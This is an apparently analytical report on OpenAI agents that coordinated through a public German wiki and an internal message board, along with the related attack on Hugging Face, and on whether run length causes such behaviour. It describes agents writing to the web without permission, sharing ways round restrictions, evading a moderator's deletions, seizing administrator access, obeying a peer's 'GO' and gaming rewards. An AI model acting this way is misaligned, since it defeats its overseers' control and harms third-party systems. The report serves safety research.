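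The records are fairly complete. From a sample of 100 messages, the investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. Their reconstructed times for individual actions are usually accurate to within a minute, but a few are off by hours. Agents also communicated in other places that the investigators didn't examine in full.

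OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided the data and could remove confidential details from the published text. It removed the size of the agents' budgets, among other details, so outside researchers can't compare how long each agent was able to run with what it contributed. That comparison would best show the effect of run length.

### The DSE Wiki

A second case came to light on 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had searched public websites for traces of agents and found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSE Wiki, an almost abandoned German site for programmers. DSE Wiki is the small public wiki from Lütje's analysis.

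The agents were working on timed research tasks and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. But they tried to edit one wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on another, DSE Wiki, on 24 May, when they began posting lists of useful links. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a human moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June.

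On 16 June the agents began to address each other directly, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged advice on getting round their restrictions. When one noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup that would last longer. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that at the peak the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator removed about 100. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

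Tasks usually had five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43.5-minute break, then 65 seconds for the next question. If every later question followed the same pattern, the whole task would take a little over three hours. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a page left by an earlier agent could keep a later one from missing the deadline.

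The 18,000 posts appear under more than 3,700 agent names, or about five posts per name, compared with roughly 60 messages and files per agent on OpenAI's internal board. If the three-hour estimate is close to right, these agents ran only briefly. Their pages stayed up, so the wiki connected agents for weeks without any one of them having to run for more than a few hours.

collusion.wiki gives several reasons for thinking that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Many had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Of about 17,000 edits on DSE Wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI lists for its own page-reading tool. From 21 June, visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI viewed the pages, and the edits stopped a day later.

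The agents' names for themselves and their use of Azure don't prove that they belonged to OpenAI, since an agent can call itself anything and other companies use Azure. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses and the sudden stop are harder to explain if the agents belonged to somebody else. The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not their reasoning, and couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test.

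OpenAI at first neither confirmed nor denied the finding. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений* cites a Reuters report in which the company said it hadn't received the study before publication and couldn't comment on its substance. OpenAI also said the case was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face and so didn't belong in its report on that incident. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. Others said that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue*.

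The company later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* reports that the company accepted it would have to change how it discloses such behaviour.

collusion.wiki agrees with OpenAI that these were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That makes the dates curious. In both places, agents began with one-way notes in May. The wiki turned into a place for direct exchange on 16 June, and the first confirmed two-way message in OpenAI's package store came less than an hour into 17 June. This could be a coincidence, especially since earlier exchanges in the store may have gone unrecorded. But if the two groups were separate and ran on related models, a change in those models in mid-June could explain both shifts, and neither would then depend on how long the agents had been running.

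## Is running time itself the cause, and does shortening it help?

Several things can look like an effect of running time, including a change in the models. Running time alone does not change a language-model agent, because its parameters stay fixed while it works. In its fiftieth hour, it differs from a fresh copy only in the text in its context, its notes and files, what other agents know about it, and how much of its budget remains. The practical question is which of these differences lead to new conventions, and whether they could accumulate just as well if no agent ran for long.

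Counting steps or hours can also mislead, because most of a run may have little effect. In the main example of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside.

### What else changes along with run length

Long runs tend to involve more agents, more capable models, a fuller shared record, harder tasks, training to collaborate and different instructions. Any of these could produce new conventions, and the evidence for some of them is better than the evidence for running time.

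The evidence of a causal effect is strongest for the shared record, because researchers have switched one on and off. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, partners almost always succeeded with a shared record and never with private records that looked the same to them. The shared record must therefore have made the difference, and it did so within minutes.

Instructions can matter almost as much. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra agents almost stopped reading each other's entries when the researchers deleted one sentence from the prompt. People who want an agent to work for days are likely to tell it to persist and keep notes, so long runs may differ from short ones in their prompts too.

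OpenAI reports an even larger effect from changing the set-up. After the attack on Hugging Face, it measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during the same kind of cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the lighter prompt it uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It changed the prompt and the software together, and it measured break-ins rather than communication. Still, no study of run length has reported an effect nearly as large.

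A small replication of the July incident also shows how much a prompt can encourage contact. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes giving five GPT-5.6 agents a shared directory and 5,000 output tokens each, with more available from a common pool. The agents raced to empty the pool, then began leaving each other notes. In another session, they started with 2,000 tokens each and discovered they could take tokens from one another, which the blogger had allowed by mistake and hadn't mentioned. But the prompt told the agents to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" in the directory, and the blogger didn't compare sessions of different lengths. The replication is therefore weak evidence that contact can form quickly, and it can't show what more time would add.

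### Tasks that nobody could solve

Communication was closely tied to task difficulty in the July tests. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

A problem that was never solved may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted correct answers, which an agent can sometimes reach in another way.

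Hard tasks also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Researchers who simply compared long runs with short ones would therefore find more problems in the long runs, even if the problems had caused the extra length.

OpenAI's chart of participation against reasoning effort partly avoids this problem, because OpenAI set the effort in advance. However, a higher setting gives an agent much more room to keep trying on a task it can't solve, and little extra on an easy one it finishes early. Separate participation rates for the 198 unsolved tasks and the other 700 would help show whether extra time matters mainly for agents that are stuck. That would be the case if participation rose with effort only among the unsolved tasks.

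### Numbers, ability and training

Wijk and colleagues attribute the ambitious projects on the board to both the number of agents and their large budgets. About 1,200 agents joined, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Even if the total was only 20,000, just 6% joined. If each agent independently had a 6% chance of joining, a test with ten agents would have only a 12% chance of producing the two participants needed for an exchange, while a test with a thousand would almost certainly produce them. A small test could therefore miss the behaviour even if its runs were as long as the real ones.

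Coordination also depends on the model, though a more capable model doesn't always coordinate more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies how well models work together when they lose nothing by helping. Over ten rounds, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed an average of 76.6 tasks, while groups running on o3 completed 15.2. In the attack on Hugging Face, far more of the agents ran on the internal research model than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell whether they were more inclined to join without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

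The evidence on training to collaborate is the weakest, because OpenAI has published no comparison with a model without that training. But OpenAI found that agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often as one training run went on, sometimes earning a reward for it. This suggests that later models may behave differently from earlier ones even when run for the same length of time.

### Studies that change only the duration

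*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* also comes closest to testing the effect of running time on a group of agents. The researchers repeated their experiment with 10 and 30 rounds and kept all other settings the same. The last two columns below are calculated from the totals, assuming the first ten rounds of a long run had the same results as a short run.

| Model | Tasks in 10 rounds | Tasks in 30 rounds | Tasks per round, first 10 | Tasks per round, next 20 |
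|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 | 261.6 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 | 215.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 122.6 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 80.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The two best cooperators earned a stable share of the maximum possible score. The o3 agents seem to have improved with time, and their messages per completed task fell from 44.1 to 19.1. The researchers suggest that the extra rounds let these agents overcome early miscoordination. GPT-5-mini appears to have slowed down. So even the direction of the effect may depend on the model, although the o3 figures are imprecise.

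The outcome here was completed tasks, which the designers wanted, and not unplanned conventions. The o3 agents may have settled on a routine that needed fewer messages, or just stopped asking for things that didn't arrive. Someone would have to read the messages to find out.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested exchanges between an attacker and a single agent in the same 180 scenarios, first with a maximum of four turns and then with ten. The share of unsafe outcomes rose from 62.9% to 80.0% for failures in which errors accumulate over several steps, but stayed at 62.9% for cases in which the agent drifted from its objective.

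The rise could come only from longer exchanges giving agents more chances to fail, without the risk per turn growing. If every turn carried the same risk, a rate of 62.9% after four turns would imply about 22% per turn, and ten turns would give about 92%. The actual figure was lower. Errors may still have built up in particular cases, because some scenarios may never provoke an unsafe action and exchanges could end early, which would lower the overall rate.

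Measurements of how agents change over time are much more common than experiments of this kind, but they are weaker evidence. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that an agent stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points between interactions 300 and 400. The researchers interpret the faster decline as a sign of feedback. However, the figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they may reflect how the simulation was built more than how real agents behave.

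| What the researchers did | Examples | What this can show about duration |
|---|---|---|
| Varied duration on its own | *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Whether longer runs change the outcome, though neither counted new conventions |
| Varied something close to duration | OpenAI's reasoning budgets, Payne and Alloui-Cros's chance of another round | A possible effect, mixed with effort or with expectations about the future |
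| Tracked change over time | Akkil and colleagues, Wijk and colleagues, TerraLingua, *Agent Drift* | When something appeared, but not whether time caused it |
| Did neither | The shared-store experiment, language models setting prices, snats | Which other causes matter |

Emergence World varied only the model, and its agents also received live news and weather. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, nobody can cleanly attribute long-run behaviour in the simulation to any single feedback loop among the agents. The operators can switch off the live signals to make runs repeatable.

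### Wiping the record and stopping the agents

Two interruptions in July 2026 were accidental tests. The first was the wipe of the agents' message board on 6 July. New agents were exchanging messages within a day of starting, even though OpenAI had removed the shared credentials earlier agents used and restricted what agents could ask the store to do.

The agents therefore didn't need an old record to communicate. But the wipe doesn't isolate the effect of running time, because the model's earlier training and the unsolved tasks could each explain why communication returned quickly.

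The other interruption, early on 12 July, left the record in place but stopped many agents at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and traffic fell. According to Wijk and colleagues, the remaining agents returned to the package store and gained administrator access to it by 13 July. Activity spread to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before staff began stopping the tests on 19 July.

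Later agents still took up the board's conventions, which suggests that the record was enough to keep those conventions going. But the stop both cut short the longest-running coordinators and reduced the number of agents, and fewer agents would send fewer messages however long they ran. To isolate the effect of run length, OpenAI would have had to replace the stopped agents immediately with the same number of fresh ones.

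A third, smaller kind of interruption affected private memory. The environments agents worked in sometimes crashed and restarted, losing recent work. Wijk and colleagues report that agents seem to have begun copying their notes to the board so the notes would survive the next restart. Erasing an agent's own files may remove much less than it appears to if there is also a shared record.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

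A better test would vary run length and the shared record independently. Researchers could compare five kinds of group, each using 1,000 agent-hours.

| Kind of group | Agents at once | Length of each run | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs, lasting record | 10 | 100 hours | Kept throughout |
| Relay, lasting record | 10 | 1 hour, then a fresh agent takes over | Kept throughout |
| Long runs, cleared record | 10 | 100 hours | Erased every hour |
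| Relay, cleared record | 10 | 1 hour, then a fresh agent takes over | Erased every hour |
| Crowd | 1,000 | 1 hour | Kept throughout |

If both kinds of group with a lasting record developed more conventions than those without one, and long runs added nothing, the record would be the cause. If long runs produced more conventions even when the record was erased every hour, something inside the agents would be building up. Comparing the crowd with the groups of ten would show whether many agents can develop as much in one hour as ten agents do in 100 hours. Running additional groups of 100 agents for 100 hours would test the effect of the number of agents at the same run length, but would use ten times the agent-hours.

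Researchers could also test what builds up during a long run by erasing the private memory of half the long-running agents every hour while leaving their files and programs alone. If those agents then behaved like the relay agents, memory would explain the difference.

All groups would need the same model, instructions, and mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Each agent would need a new task as soon as it finished one. Otherwise, the long runs would gradually fill with stuck agents, and the effect of running time would be mixed up with the effect of task difficulty.

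The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a convention. They might require that 80% of a group's messages in an hour follow a format that agents working alone use less than 20% of the time. They could record how long the first reply takes, how many types of message the group uses, and whether agents ignore messages in the wrong format. The people judging the messages shouldn't know which kind of group produced them.

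If conventions appeared in 20% of relay groups and 40% of groups with long runs, such an experiment would need about 80 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running all five kinds in the table would then take 400,000 agent-hours. A pilot with ten-hour runs and a fresh relay agent every six minutes would take a tenth of that, but might miss anything that develops slowly.

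The results might still not carry over to larger systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to aim for findings that apply to large, complex systems of advanced agents, and expects this to be difficult. It also asks which network structures make groups fragile. Ten agents that can all read the same record may behave differently from a thousand that each receive messages from only a few others.

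### Limiting how long agents run

Developers have limited conversation length before. In February 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had produced hostile and bizarre replies in long conversations, Microsoft capped them at five turns, saying that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The cap frustrated users who wanted longer conversations, and Microsoft raised it to six turns within days and to 30 by June. Microsoft was also changing the chatbot during those months, so it's unclear how much the cap itself helped.

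Some evidence suggests that limits would help with agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was driven mainly by agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning effort. Many continued for days after finding the correct answer to their task, still trying to fool a judge that OpenAI wasn't using. A tighter limit would have ended some of these runs before the attack began.

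A smaller budget would also have defeated part of the test's purpose, because OpenAI had set such large budgets to find out the most its models could do. An agent that stops early may look less capable than it is. Limits can also stop agents before they recover. The o3 agents that did poorly in ten rounds completed about twice as many tasks per round over the next twenty.

Limiting the length of each run does little if the record persists after the run ends, as it did on DSE Wiki. Short budgets could even encourage some risky behaviour. Coordinators on OpenAI's board looked for agents with little budget left to carry out their riskiest experiments, and if every agent had a short budget, such agents would always be available.

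A limit could instead depend on the task. If a developer expects a task to take 20 operations, stopping the agent after 40 would leave some room for mistakes but end a run that would otherwise have reached 80. This requires a reasonable estimate of the task's length, which is hard to make for open-ended research.

In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that whenever an agent gains a new capability, developers should reconsider which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. He thinks OpenAI relied too much on its assessment at the start of the test. Under his approach, if an agent obtained a password in its fifth minute, developers would review it immediately instead of at the end of its hour. Frequent reviews would slow the work, and someone would have to decide which changes are important enough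 to require one.

### Clearing memory and separating records

Clearing an agent's memory prevents it from building on its own earlier discoveries. It also makes the agent forget useful work and any corrections it has received. Clearing memory every hour would make any long chain of discoveries much less likely, including one the developer wanted.

Clearing a shared record interferes with its intended use. OpenAI's agents used the package store to install software, and engineers at Thoughtworks benefited from plans that their coding agents could read. The return of messages after 6 July also suggests that a single wipe has only a brief effect when agents can write to the same place again.

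The results with private stores better support separating the records. A developer could give each agent its own place to write and read-only access to the common software. Agents assigned to the same project then couldn't help each other through their private stores, so the developer would have to provide another channel when collaboration is useful.

### Stopping when a task is impossible

OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks are a strong reason to teach agents to stop. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that did any of these would have less reason to look for other agents, whatever its time limit.

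An impossible task can look much like a hard one. Suppose an agent tells them apart correctly 90% of the time. On a test like OpenAI's, with 198 impossible tasks and 700 possible ones, it would rightly stop on about 178 but also give up on 70 that it might have solved. If a developer penalized giving up more heavily, agents would keep working on some of those 70, but they would also persist with more of the impossible ones.

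Removing broken tasks would avoid this trade-off. OpenAI tries to repair them, but reports that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task in a large training run can be solved as intended. In a test of maximum ability, it is also hard to tell whether a task is impossible or just too difficult for every model so far.

### Training and testing over longer periods

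OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to stay within their original permissions when they encounter new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers. In the July records, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI is developing separate training to make models distrust such instructions.

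Training on long tasks is expensive and can reinforce unintended behaviour. In OpenAI's earlier training runs, some agents earned rewards after getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which made this behaviour more likely later. Longer training tasks give agents more opportunities to do this, so they need rewards that take account of how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI says its safety work after the incident has brought significant costs and delays to its research.

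Longer tests would address the gap between testing and use. RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, gives agents up to eight hours. Vending-Bench runs exceed 20 million tokens, though the decisions involved are simple. Akkil and colleagues point out that companies may deploy agents for weeks or months.

The gap between testing and deployment matters even if longer running time only gives unwanted events more chances to occur. A test of 100 agents for eight hours covers 800 agent-hours. A deployment of 1,000 agents for 30 days covers 720,000, or 900 times as many. At a constant risk per agent-hour, an event with a 1% chance of appearing in the test is almost certain to appear in the deployment. More short tests would narrow the gap, but they could still miss conventions that build up over time.

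A test as long as that deployment would take 30 days, and by then the developer may have a newer model. Long tests also carry risks, since the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test with budgets of several days. Testing fresh agents with a record that others have built up over weeks takes less time, though the testers still have to let that record build up once.

Since October, OpenAI has described further safeguards that don't depend on shorter runs. In a publication on 18 November, the company said that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). EconoTimes highlights wider monitoring and restrictions on internet access, both of which can apply from the start of a run.
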